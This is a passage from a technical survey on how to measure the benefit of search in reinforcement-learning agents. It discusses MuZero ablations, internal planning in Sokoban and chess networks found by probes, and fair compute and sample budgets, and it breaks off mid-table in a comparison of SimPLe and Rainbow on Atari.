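MuZero can use search to produce targets for the policy to learn from, to choose the actions that generate training data, and to choose actions in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions that used deep search for only some of these purposes. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

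| Version | Deep search for learning targets | Search for gathering data | Search in the final test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The One-Step version still looks one step ahead to compute its learning targets. None of the first four versions searches in the final test, so the rise from 46.7% to 90.3% comes from using search in training. Learn+Data trains the same way as full MuZero, so the remaining 9.7 points are an estimate of search gain. In a separate test of saved agents on every task except Go, Hamrick and colleagues measured a gain of 7.4 points.

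### Do discount or episode length predict the gains?

There are large differences between tasks that the medians don't show. The table below lists the tasks by search gain, using the median scores with and without search in the final test. The last column is on the 0-to-100 scale.

| Task | Discount factor | Discount horizon | Episode limit | Policy alone | With search | Search gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
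| Acrobot | 0.995 | 200 | 1,000 steps | 203 | 620 | 67.4 |
| 9x9 Go | −1 | Infinite | Not reported | 40% | 72% | 44.5 |
| Humanoid | 0.995 | 200 | 1,000 steps | 692 | 788 | 12.3 |
| Sokoban | 0.99 | 100 | Not reported | 85% | 97% | 11.9 |
| Ms. Pacman | 0.995 | 200 | Not reported | 41,960 | 45,347 | 7.5 |
| Cheetah | 0.995 | 200 | 1,000 steps | 840 | 886 | 5.2 |
| Minipacman | 0.97 | 33 | Not reported | 300 | 310 | 3.2 |
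| Hero | 0.995 | 200 | Not reported | 29,970 | 29,917 | −0.3 |

In Go, the discount factor is −1 because one network plays both sides, and a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other. The value changes sign with every move, but rewards don't shrink with delay, so the discount horizon is infinite. The formula 1/(1−γ) doesn't apply here, because it would give a horizon of half a step.

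Hamrick and colleagues chose the tasks partly for their range of episode lengths but don't report those lengths. The three control tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has a standard limit of 1,000 simulator steps per episode. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) lists the same limit for some of its runs on the suite, with each action repeated for two steps, which allows 500 decisions per episode.

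The gains from search don't rise or fall consistently with either measure. The largest and smallest gains both occur among the five tasks with a discount factor of 0.995. The three control tasks share a time limit as well as a discount factor, yet their gains are 67.4, 12.3 and 5.2 points. A 9x9 Go game is usually much shorter than a control episode, but search added far more in Go than in Cheetah or Humanoid. Sparse rewards may help explain the large gain in Acrobot, since a policy gets little feedback there until it has almost succeeded.

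Eight tasks can illustrate this point but are too few to settle it. The tasks also differ in their actions, rewards and networks, and in how much the agent searched: 10 simulations per decision in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the others. These differences could hide a real effect of task length.

The order of tasks by how much search helped also depends on how we express the gain. Search cut Sokoban failures from 15% to 3%, removing 80% of them. In Go, it cut losses from 60% to 28%, removing 53%. By this measure, search helped more in Sokoban, although Hamrick and colleagues conclude that only Acrobot and Go benefited strongly from search in the final test. Where a task has a success rate, studies should report it with and without search so that readers can calculate the gain either way.

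### How deep the search needs to be

Hamrick and colleagues also limited the depth of the search tree to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or left it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations fixed. They applied these limits during training and then scored the policy without search. The experiment therefore tests how deep the search needs to be during training, which can differ from the depth the agent needs when acting.

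Tree depth made little difference in most tasks. Deeper trees helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman but hurt in Minipacman. Even in Sokoban and Go, a two-step tree produced a reasonably strong policy. One possible reason is that training repeats the search many times. Each round improves the value function, so the next two-step search can use information from further ahead.

Another experiment tested whether the search needs to balance promising actions against untried ones after the first move. Sampling later actions from the policy instead worked about as well in every environment except Go.

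A planner without a good value function may need to look much further ahead. *Think Fast and Far* (2026) tests a planner for tasks with hidden information, including a maze and a problem with several drones. Under a tight time limit, performance fell when the search tree was too shallow or too deep. A good rule of thumb was to set the depth to roughly the number of steps needed to solve a version of the problem without randomness, which is close to the solution length.

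How much search adds can depend more on the rewards than on the length of the episode. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, Son, Lee and Kim (2025) trained a sequence model that predicts rewards and future returns as well as actions. Where rewards were frequent and informative, comparing actions one step ahead was enough for competitive performance. Meta-World, the robot-manipulation benchmark they used, has such rewards, and its episodes last 500 steps. Their shortest episodes, at 20 steps, are in a grid world that gives a reward only at a hidden goal.

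### Longer searches in Go and Atari

Go gives the clearest example of a large search gain. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) measured the strength of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned entirely by playing against itself. It had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its neural network chose moves without search. If the Elo formula holds over a gap this large, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version that searches.

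Extra search helped MuZero more in Go than in Atari, even though an Atari game can involve thousands of decisions, far more than a game of Go. According to the original MuZero paper, the Go agent trained with 800 simulations per move and kept improving when its searches were up to a hundred times longer. The Atari agent trained with 50 simulations per move, improved up to about 100, and then levelled off or declined slightly. It also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy. The paper attributes the difference between the games to MuZero's model, which is probably less accurate in Atari, so these results don't show whether the games themselves need different amounts of search.

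Hamrick and colleagues tested their saved agents with up to 625 simulations. Extra search slightly helped in Acrobot and Sokoban, hurt in Minipacman and had no clear effect in the other four tasks. With 625 simulations, the agents' median score was 4.7 points lower than with their usual budget.

Replacing the learned model with the real simulator produced better curves, and scores rose with the number of simulations in every task except Hero. Most gains over the usual budget were small, with a median of about 2 points, but Ms. Pacman scores more than doubled at 625 simulations. Some of this improvement may come from hidden information, because the simulator tracks when the ghosts will stop being edible and the agent can't see this. A simulator that reveals hidden facts makes search look more useful than it would be for an agent with only its observations.

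### One task with two different gains

How much search adds depends on the agent as well as the task. Spieler and Behnke compared two agents for continuous control, TD-MPC2 and BMPC. Both search by sampling action sequences, scoring them with a learned model and value function, and refining the best ones. TD-MPC2 trains its policy to choose actions with high estimated values. BMPC, which builds on TD-MPC2, trains its policy to imitate the planner.

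| Control Suite task | TD-MPC2 policy | TD-MPC2 with planner | BMPC policy | BMPC with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot Swingup | 551 | 595 | 564 | 587 |
| Dog Walk | 298 | 933 | 930 | 937 |
| Humanoid Run | 65 | 344 | 458 | 528 |
| Humanoid Walk | 142 | 899 | 930 | 917 |
| Mean of eight tasks | 367 | 657 | 706 | 711 |

On Humanoid Walk, search raised the TD-MPC2 policy's score by 757 points and lowered the BMPC policy's score by 13. The task, its time limit and its best solution were the same for both agents, so no measure based on the task alone could predict both results. Lookahead depth, measured with each agent's own value function, might predict both because it assigns depth 0 to decisions the policy already gets right.

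TD-MPC2 also gained little on Acrobot and a great deal on the humanoid tasks, the reverse of MuZero's results. The two studies used different versions of these tasks, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that the order of the gains in the eight-task table could change with another agent.

Training a policy to imitate the planner doesn't always remove the gain from search. On HumanoidBench, a set of harder humanoid tasks, BMPC did better with its planner on seven of eight. In the maze task, it scored 121 without the planner and 349 with it. Each task had three training runs, and many of the differences are within the variation between runs.

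*Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) makes a much broader comparison, using frozen TD-MPC2 agents on 103 control tasks. On the Control Suite tasks, the average score was 560 for the policy alone and 820 with the full planner, a gain of 260. The planner normally samples 512 candidate sequences. With only 64, the score was 639, so a test with this smaller budget would have found less than a third of the gain.

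They also trained a separate policy to imitate the finished planner. On MyoSuite, where the agent controls simulated muscles, TD-MPC2's own policy succeeded 18% of the time, the imitating policy 35% and the planner 40%. The planner therefore adds 22 points over TD-MPC2's own policy and 5 over the imitating policy. The first comparison measures search gain as defined here, because both scores use the same weights. The second better indicates whether a reactive policy could do the task.

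Searching at every step may also be unnecessary. When Goh and colleagues used the planner for half the steps in the Control Suite and the imitating policy for the rest, the average score was 813, which is 190 points above the imitating policy alone and 7 below full planning. The planner had no control over which steps it handled, so occasional search must have been able to correct many of the policy's mistakes.

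### Comparisons that change more than search

Alver and Precup compare decision-time planning with background planning, but their two kinds of agent also learn in different ways, so the comparison doesn't directly measure search gain. In the classical versions, the decision-time planner improves a fixed policy once, while the background planner keeps improving its policy until it stops changing. The background planner, which relies more on the model, does better if the model correctly predicts which of the two resulting policies will do better in the real environment. If the model ranks them in the wrong order, the decision-time planner does better.

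The modern versions use neural networks and combine a short search with a learned value function. Alver and Precup tested them on MiniGrid navigation tasks, with searches of 1, 5 and 15 steps. Longer searches performed slightly worse because the model's errors accumulated. Background planning was hurt more by training its value function partly on imagined experience, which slowed learning and sometimes kept the agent from getting close to the best performance. Some of the advantage of decision-time planning therefore came from cleaner training data.

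One could find out how much of the decision-time planner's lead in the transfer tests came from search by switching off search on the test layouts.

Adding a new evaluator causes a similar problem. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) keeps a robot-control policy frozen but trains a separate network to score the actions the policy proposes. The success rates below are from a navigation benchmark.

| How the agent chooses | Success |
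|---|---|
| One proposed action | 39.2% |
| Majority vote among several proposals | 43.3% |
| Evaluator trained on the policy's own results | 50.8% |
| Evaluator trained on tree-search results | 56.1% |

Majority voting, which needs no evaluator, gives only 4 of the 17 points of improvement. Most of the other 13 depend on what the evaluator learned in additional training. To isolate the gain from search, every network used in the search must therefore already be part of the trained agent, and freezing the policy alone is not enough.

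### Why a small gain can hide a need for search

Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy. Any amount of search then made performance much worse, even when the planner used the real simulator. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five simulations try each action once. With five simulations, the agent picked the action that led to the highest estimated value and did far worse than the policy alone.

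The likely cause is that the value function had learned mostly from situations that the policy tends to reach. Its estimates were less reliable after actions that the policy rarely takes, and breadth-first search used the highest estimates without allowing for their errors. MuZero's usual tree search avoids many such actions because the policy gives them low probabilities. An experimenter who tested only breadth-first search would have measured a large negative gain on Sokoban, although the usual search gives a positive one.

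This problem can also make gain appear to fall as tasks become less familiar. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) describes an agent that guides a solver for combinatorial optimization problems. On combinatorial auctions, planning with a learned model improved the agent's decisions on ordinary test instances but not on transfer instances, where inaccurate value predictions made the search less effective. If the less familiar instances in a study are also longer, readers could wrongly conclude that longer tasks need search less. Repeating the test with an exact simulator and, on small instances, exact values can show whether the planner is the cause.

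**The benefit of search is hard to measure when a task is too easy or too hard.** An agent that already succeeds on 99% of layouts can gain at most one percentage point from search, even if each success requires careful planning. A task can also be so hard that the agent almost always fails with or without search. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) reports such floor effects in its hardest domains, which made differences between versions of the system harder to see. Researchers should choose instances on which the policy's success rate without search is not close to 0% or 100%.

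Search can add little even when an agent has plenty of room to improve. On Meta-World, Goh and colleagues found success rates of 82% for the TD-MPC2 policy and 84% with the planner. When they added noise, pushes and changes in gravity, the rates fell to 49% and 51%, so search still added only two percentage points.

Because MuZero trains its policy on its own searches, the policy may already make many of the choices it would make with search. In Sokoban, the Data version of MuZero, which searched to gather experience but didn't use deep search for its learning targets, scored 0. With search in both parts of training, the policy scored 88.1 without searching in the final test. Search was therefore essential for learning Sokoban, but searching in the final test added only 11.9 points. *MODIP* (2026) found a similar effect in control tasks. Training on data from a planner improved the policy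 itself, although planning still added more in several of the harder settings.

The benefit an agent absorbs from search during training may not carry over to new layouts. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on unfamiliar ones. Search with the real simulator helped most when the agent had trained on few mazes. But the agents still scored much lower than agents trained directly on the test distribution, and their performance began to fall at 3,125 simulations. Search with the learned model improved performance only very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply.

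A small gain from search on fresh layouts can therefore occur because the policy generalises well or because the planner generalises badly. The policy's score without search helps to distinguish the two, since it should be high if the policy generalises well, whether or not the network plans internally.

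## Checking what a network can work out without a planner

A reactive policy can match a planner only if the network can represent a good policy. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2020) proves that an ordinary network may be unable to do so even when the rules of the task are very simple. The proof does not rule out networks that plan internally, and researchers have since found signs of this in networks that play Sokoban and chess.

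### A simple task with a complicated policy

In Dong and colleagues' task, the state is a number s between 0 and 1, which is easiest to follow in binary (0.6875 is 0.1011). The first action doubles s and drops anything before the point, which moves every digit one place to the left and deletes the first. The second action does the same and then adds 2^(−H), where H is the discount horizon, 1/(1−γ). This changes digit H from 0 to 1. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the first digit is 1, and a small penalty each time it uses the second action.

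For H = 4, γ is 0.75 and the second action adds 1/16. From the state 0.10110, the first action leads to 0.0110 and the second to 0.0111. The extra 1 yields a reward four steps after the action, when it is worth 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. This exceeds the penalty of about 0.21, so adding is worthwhile. If the fifth digit were already 1, adding would turn it into 0 and carry into the digit before it, and the gain would be smaller than the penalty. The best policy is therefore to add only when the fifth digit is 0.

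This rule is short to state, but a network that receives s as a single number has to reproduce its graph. The fifth binary digit switches between 0 and 1 each time s increases by 1/32, so the graph of the policy has 32 pieces. The graph of the next state has at most 3 pieces for each action. In general, the best policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, which is about 2.5 × 10³⁰ when γ = 0.99. A standard network with one hidden layer of d units can produce at most d + 1 pieces.

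Lookahead lets the network use a simpler Q-function because each simulated step moves the important digit one place closer to the front. After three steps, the fifth digit is in second place, and a Q-function with only 4 pieces is enough to act optimally. Dong and colleagues prove that 2^(H−k+1) pieces are enough with k steps of lookahead. Each extra step halves this number but doubles the computation for a planner that tries every action sequence.

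A far simpler policy, which never adds, finds a 1 in the first position half the time, and for large H this gives it about 73% of the best possible return. By the main theorem, a policy needs at least on the order of e^(cH)/H pieces to reach 92%, for some constant c above 0. No network of constant depth can reach 92% if its width grows only polynomially with H.

### Separating the discount from the delay

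H is both the discount horizon and the number of steps before a changed digit yields a reward. A planner with no value function must therefore look at least H steps ahead. Because the discount horizon and the lookahead depth both increase with H, we can't tell from the theorem which of them makes the policy complicated.

A small change to the task separates them. Let D be the delay, so the second action adds 2^(−D), and keep the original penalty with D in place of H, which gives 2(γ^(D−1) − γ^D). For any γ above 2/3, the best policy is then to add only when digit D + 1 is 0. Turning that 0 into a 1 is worth γ^D, which is more than the penalty, while a carry gains at most half the penalty.

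| Delay, D | γ | Discount horizon | Pieces in the best policy | Return from never adding, compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 4 | 32 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 100 | 32 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 4 | 2,048 | 98% |

In this family of tasks, the delay alone determines how complicated the best policy is, while the discount factor determines how much return an agent loses by using a simple policy. With a delay of 10 and a discount horizon of 4, the best policy is very complicated, but an agent that uses a simple one loses only 2% of the return.

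### How often complicated policies occur

Dong and colleagues also generated 1,000 random tasks, each with 10 steps, two actions and rules of at most four pieces. In 8.6% of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. When they used a semi-random method that made the rules fluctuate more, 68.7% of the resulting tasks had best policies with more than 1,000 pieces. Complicated policies therefore also occur outside the hand-built example, although the 68.7% figure comes from a method designed to produce them.

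For one of the generated tasks, the best policy had 765 pieces and its Q-function had about 40,000. A DQN agent with 16,384 hidden units did not find a near-optimal policy in a million training episodes. Two methods that used a learned model only for background planning did not find one either. When a DQN agent searched three steps ahead with a learned model at test time, its reward was close to the best possible.

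Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to the limits of what the network can represent. That may not be the whole explanation, because 16,384 units are enough in principle for a policy with 765 pieces. Training may have failed to find that policy.

The theorem is also limited to networks of constant depth, which matters for comparisons with search because a deeper network can, in principle, replace lookahead. Each additional layer can multiply the number of pieces, so H layers of d units can produce up to (d+1)^H. Dong and colleagues note that a network with H layers could represent the Q-function by simulating the lookahead update layer by layer, but they tried this kind of network and found it hard to train even on a toy task.

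They found no realistic benchmark where a large enough network couldn't represent a good policy. With enough samples, a standard model-free algorithm matched the best known performance on all of the several simulated robot tasks they looked at, including controlling a humanoid and turning a cube in a robot hand. Adding search helped agents do well with fewer samples but didn't improve the fully trained ones. The rules of a task can also be harder to represent than its best policy, for example when parts of the world are hard to predict but have no effect on reward.

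### Sokoban agents that benefit from extra time

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network called DRC to play Sokoban without a planner or an explicit model. DRC(D, N) has D layers and runs all of them N times before each action, so DRC(3,3) does nine layers of computation per action. Its memory has the same grid layout as the board and carries over from one action to the next. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unfamiliar levels from the easiest set. A large ResNet, which has no recurrence, solved 96%.

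Guez and colleagues tested whether DRC could use more computation by making trained agents start each level with up to 10 actions that had no effect. During these "thinking steps", the network kept processing the same board with its weights unchanged. Success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory did not improve.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that levels DRC(3,3) solved only with more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. When six thinking steps made a level solvable, the agent without those steps had put its first box on a target about four steps too early. But the number of thinking steps a level needed was only weakly related to how many states A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. For the smaller DRC(1,1), levels that needed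 more thinking steps did not have longer solutions.

During normal play, the agent also sometimes gained time to compute by walking in a loop early in a level without touching a box, even though each step reduced its reward. Giving it six thinking steps removed about 75% of these loops. An agent's episode length can therefore include time spent computing, which is another reason not to use its own runs to measure a task's length.

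### Reading and changing the network's plan

Better performance with extra time could also come from heuristics that need several rounds of computation. Bush and colleagues looked for a plan using linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did much better than probes that received only the board. During five thinking steps, the decoded plan became steadily better at predicting what the agent later did.

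Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network with γ = 0.97, which gives a discount horizon of 33 steps. They found that a similar probe could predict at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance, so the network's plan extended beyond the discount horizon.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the network's activity to favour the long route. When they edited the plan for the agent's path, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. When they edited the plan for a box's path, the success rate was 56% to 81%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in at most 34% of cases on average, so the agent's behaviour depends on these plans.

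It is less clear whether the network searches. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not do this. A year later, a team with several of the same members traced the planning process through the network's weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that DRC(3,3) builds a plan as follows:

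1. The network marks possible first moves next to the boxes and targets.
2. It extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, a few moves each time the layers run.
3. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked path and removes part of it.
4. If two paths for the same box conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

The 2025 paper concludes that the network is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The network's internal objective also differs from the training reward, which penalizes every step, though the difference is harmless. The activity that represents a path doesn't record its length, and the network usually chooses shorter paths because they connect first.

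The process compares paths by the strength of their activity. It may not count as search under the 2024 definition, but it does some of the work that an external planner would otherwise have to do.

### When length alone defeats an internal planner

The 2024 study also tested DRC(3,3) on boards larger than the 10-by-10 ones it had trained on, after replacing the network's output stage. In one set of levels, the agent had to push boxes along a simple but long route through zigzag lanes. It solved these levels up to 15 by 15 and failed on larger ones, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

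Based on their account of the network, the 2025 team made its path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong. This let the network maintain longer paths and solve a 40-by-40 level. A weakness in how the network maintains its plans may therefore explain the failure on the zigzag levels.

An external planner would probably help the original network on the larger zigzag levels, so search gain would rise with solution length. But these levels are similar to the corridor, which a simple rule can solve. The gain would come from a fault in this network's internal planning, and another network might show no gain.

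### Using more layers instead of recurrence

Removing recurrence doesn't necessarily remove internal planning. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study included a ResNet, which starts its computation again for every action. Its internal activity predicted future box movements about as well as DRC(3,3)'s did. The plan improved across layers within a single decision, mostly in the early and middle ones.

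Guez and colleagues compared three networks that each do nine layers of computation per action. DRC(9,1) has nine different layers, DRC(1,9) runs one layer nine times, and DRC(3,3) runs a stack of three layers three times. On the easiest levels, DRC(1,9) did worse than the other two. DRC(9,1) learned more slowly at first than DRC(3,3) but reached similar performance. When trained on medium-difficulty levels, DRC(9,1) solved 94%, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3). Repeating a layer adds computation without adding weights, so these results suggest that an agent needs both computation and weights.

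DRC(9,1) solved 80% of the hardest levels without a planner in less than 48 minutes. A tree search guided by the much smaller DRC(1,1) solved 94% but took 10 hours. The deeper network could therefore do much of what the smaller one did with external search. The comparison doesn't show whether it could have done the rest, because the tree search had more than twelve times as long.

### Looking ahead in chess

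Chess programs usually rely on external search, but neural networks can also play very well without it. Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a network that arguably approached grandmaster strength without external search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a network of at least similar strength, the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine uses Monte Carlo tree search, but they tested the network alone. The 15-layer network had learned from games in which an earlier version used tree search.

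Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. They then replaced the network's internal activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered position. The square where the player would next move a piece, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Replacing its activity in one of the middle layers reduced the odds of the correct move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The equivalent fall was to about 37% for the most important of the other squares, excluding those directly involved in the first move or the alteration.

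A probe could also identify that later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult positions. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives. They also selected puzzles likely to require lookahead, and the network may use simpler rules in most other positions.

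Later work addresses some of these limits. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also found evidence that the network considers several possible sequences of moves, although the network's behaviour varied greatly between positions.

A network can look ahead and still choose the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies puzzles where Leela's lookahead might either have failed or been overridden, and argues that learned preferences can override it. External search could then improve the result even though the network had already looked ahead, so a large gain from search doesn't prove that a network has no internal planning.

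### Checks to run with a search comparison

A search gain of zero doesn't show that a task needs no search, because the network may be planning internally. Suppose a shallow network solves 5% of fresh 8-step puzzles alone and 95% with a planner, while a deeper network solves 93% alone and 95% with the same planner. The search gain is 90 points for the first network and 2 for the second on the same puzzles. A study that tested only the deeper network could mistake the puzzle for a task that needs no search, like the corridor.

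Several checks can help distinguish these cases:

- Train networks of different depths on the same data and measure the search gain of each on the same instances. If the gain shrinks as depth increases, the deeper networks may be doing the planner's work. Since extra layers usually add weights, the study should include a shallow, wider network with about as many weights as the deep one.
- Vary how many times a recurrent network runs its layers before acting. This changes the amount of computation without changing the number of weights.
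- Train a version whose memory resets before every action. Guez and colleagues did this with DRC(1,1), which still solved about 95% of the easiest Sokoban levels, so most of those levels don't require a plan that carries over between actions. Resetting the memory only at test time would be less informative, because the network would be in a situation it had never met in training.
- Give a trained recurrent network thinking steps, and increase their number until performance stops improving. A single number can mislead: DRC(3,3) solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps and failed it with 32 or more.
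- Use probes to look for a plan, then edit the plan and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted. Probes on the raw observation and random edits provide the necessary baselines.

The first four checks measure how much extra computation helps a network, but it can help without the network comparing alternatives, as written reasoning can in language models. Researchers should therefore repeat these checks on a control task of similar length that needs no lookahead, such as following a corridor. If extra depth or thinking steps help just as much there, the improvement on the original task is not evidence of internal search.

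Testing with added thinking steps can also miss planning that the agent already does by pausing on its own. In the 2024 Sokoban study, most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million of about 2 billion training steps. On medium-difficulty levels, the benefit later declined slowly. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network had become better at deciding when to pause. Researchers should therefore test saved versions from throughout training and count any steps the agent spends pacing.

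Internal planning also affects the measured lookahead depth. A decision the network gets right has a depth of 0, even if the network had to work out a long plan internally. To estimate how much lookahead the task itself requires, researchers should also measure the depth for a shallow network that does little internal planning.

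## Equalising samples, compute and tuning

A deep network may match a shallow one that searches, but it needs more computation for every action and every training update. If a comparison does not account for such differences, its result may reflect which agent had more resources. Search gain avoids part of the problem because both scores come from the same weights, so only the computation per action differs. The problem returns when a study compares separately trained agents, or compares search gain between short and long tasks.

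### Six budgets to report

| Budget | What to count | Hold it equal to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | Decisions in the real task, including those used to train a model | Which agent learns more from scarce experience |
| Episodes | Complete runs of the task | Which agent learns more from the same number of outcomes |
| Gradient updates | Updates multiplied by batch size | Whether one agent did better only because it trained more on its data |
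| Training compute | Operations for all networks, including any search while gathering data | Which agent makes better use of a fixed training budget |
| Compute per action | Operations, or time, between observation and action | Which agent acts better under a deadline |
| Tuning trials | Settings tried, multiplied by the runs of each | Any of the above |

If a planner uses an exact simulator, the study should also report the number of simulated moves, since each one reveals as much as a real step.

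No experiment can equalise all six. For example, when an agent's skill affects how long its episodes last, agents given the same number of episodes can take different numbers of steps. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, gave an agent a learned model of a small four-room maze and let it search a fixed number of steps ahead before each move. They ran every version for 100 episodes, but the versions that searched further ahead took fewer steps in total and so had less experience.

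### Equal steps give long tasks fewer outcomes

Suppose a task gives its only reward at the end, and an experimenter trains one agent on a 100-step version and another on a 10,000-step version. Each agent gets 10 million environment steps.

| | 100-step task | 10,000-step task |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in 10 million steps | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Rewards, if 1% of episodes succeed | 1,000 | 10 |
| Steps needed for 100,000 episodes | 10 million | 1 billion |

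The agent on the longer task sees 100 times fewer final outcomes, so search gain could rise just because the policy had learned less, as in the MNIST task.

Giving both agents 100,000 episodes fixes this but gives the second agent 100 times as much experience. If the agents update their networks at the same rate per step, the second agent also gets 100 times as many updates. The experimenter could update its network 100 times less often per step, but then each step would be used in far fewer updates.

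It is therefore worth running the comparison both with equal steps and with equal episodes. If search gain rises with length only when steps are equal, a shortage of outcomes is the likely cause. If it rises in both cases, that explanation is weaker, although long tasks can also make value functions harder to learn, as Park and colleagues showed with their combination lock. Frequent rewards reduce the shortage of outcomes.

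Testing has the same problem. A test budget of 100,000 steps allows 1,000 episodes of the short task and 10 of the long one. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 episodes and about 31 with 10. Studies should use the same number of test episodes for every task, even though long tasks then take many more steps to test.

### What a search agent costs

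The easiest way to see how much compute search uses is to count forward passes. A forward pass runs the network once on one input. Suppose two agents use the same network. Before each action, one agent evaluates the current state and runs 50 simulations, each of which evaluates one new state, for a total of 51 passes. The other agent evaluates only the current state. Both train on each sample four times, and each time takes about as much compute as three forward passes, because the agent must also work out how to change the weights.

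| Cost per environment step | Search agent | Reactive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the action | 51 | 1 |
| Training on the sample | 4 × 3 = 12 | 12 |
| Total | 63 | 13 |

With equal samples, the search agent therefore uses 63/13, or about 4.8, times as much compute, excluding the compute used to train its model. The ratio depends heavily on the settings. It rises to about 63 with 800 simulations per action, but falls to 1.4 with the original 50 simulations if the agents train on each sample 40 times instead of four.

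If the search agent takes 10 million steps, it uses 630 million units of compute, which would give the reactive agent about 48 million steps. To equalise compute per action instead, the experimenter could give the reactive agent a network that needs 51 times as much compute to run. That network would also need 51 times as much compute to train, bringing the total to 663 units per step, so 630 million units would allow only about 950,000 steps. With training compute fixed, the reactive agent therefore cannot have both 48 million steps and as much compute per action as the search agent.

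Spending all the extra compute on more steps may also be a poor choice. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide training compute between a larger network and more data. They calculated compute as operations per frame multiplied by the number of frames, and trained a model-free agent on Starpilot and Craftax, two games with randomly generated levels. In both games, the best network size, measured in operations per frame, grew roughly as compute to the power 0.43 or 0.44.

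By that rule, a reactive agent with 4.8 times as much compute should have a network that uses about twice as much compute per sample, and should train on only 2.4 times as many samples. The best batch size would also rise, by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9. These exact figures may not hold for other agents, because Zheng and colleagues studied only one algorithm. They left planning agents for future work, noting that the compute calculation may then have to include planning steps. But the experimenter should at least choose the network size and batch size again after changing the compute budget.

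Comparing networks at a single compute budget can also give a misleading ranking. In Craftax, the larger of two networks did better at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents were switching from fighting enemies to finding the dungeon. Replacing one skill with another didn't require a larger network, and the smaller network saw more frames for the same compute. Testing only the middle budget would have wrongly suggested that the smaller network was better in general.

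Zheng and colleagues also set a record on Craftax, scoring 54.0% when the best published result had been 20.6%. Their agent trained on 135 billion frames and the earlier one on 4 billion. They say they aimed for the best use of compute, not data. The result is impressive by that standard, but it doesn't show that their agent learns more from each frame.

### SimPLe and Rainbow on Atari

A dispute about Atari games shows how much the choice of budget and tuning can matter. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) introduced SimPLe, which learns to predict the next screen and reward, then uses PPO to train a policy inside the predicted game. Its budget was about 100,000 interactions with each real game, or two hours of play. The main competitor was Rainbow, a model-free descendant of DQN that stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly. Neither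 agent searches when it acts, so the dispute concerns background planning.

Kaiser and colleagues reported that SimPLe learned from fewer samples than Rainbow on almost all of 26 games. On more than half, Rainbow needed at least twice as many interactions to reach the same score. They had spent considerable time tuning Rainbow, but only on Pong and for its performance after a million interactions, whereas the comparison gave it 100,000.

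Van Hasselt and colleagues changed three of Rainbow's original settings:

- It updated its network after every interaction instead of every fourth.
- It began learning after 1,600 interactions. The original setting was 20,000, a fifth of the whole budget.
- It added up rewards over 20 steps, instead of 3, before relying on its value estimate.

This version matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% ahead by 100,000. It beat SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games, although van Hasselt and colleagues had not tuned it exhaustively. But they compared it with results from the first draft of the SimPLe paper. Kaiser and colleagues later improved their agent and reported a tie in their updated paper.

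| Comparison at about 100,000 interactions | Result |
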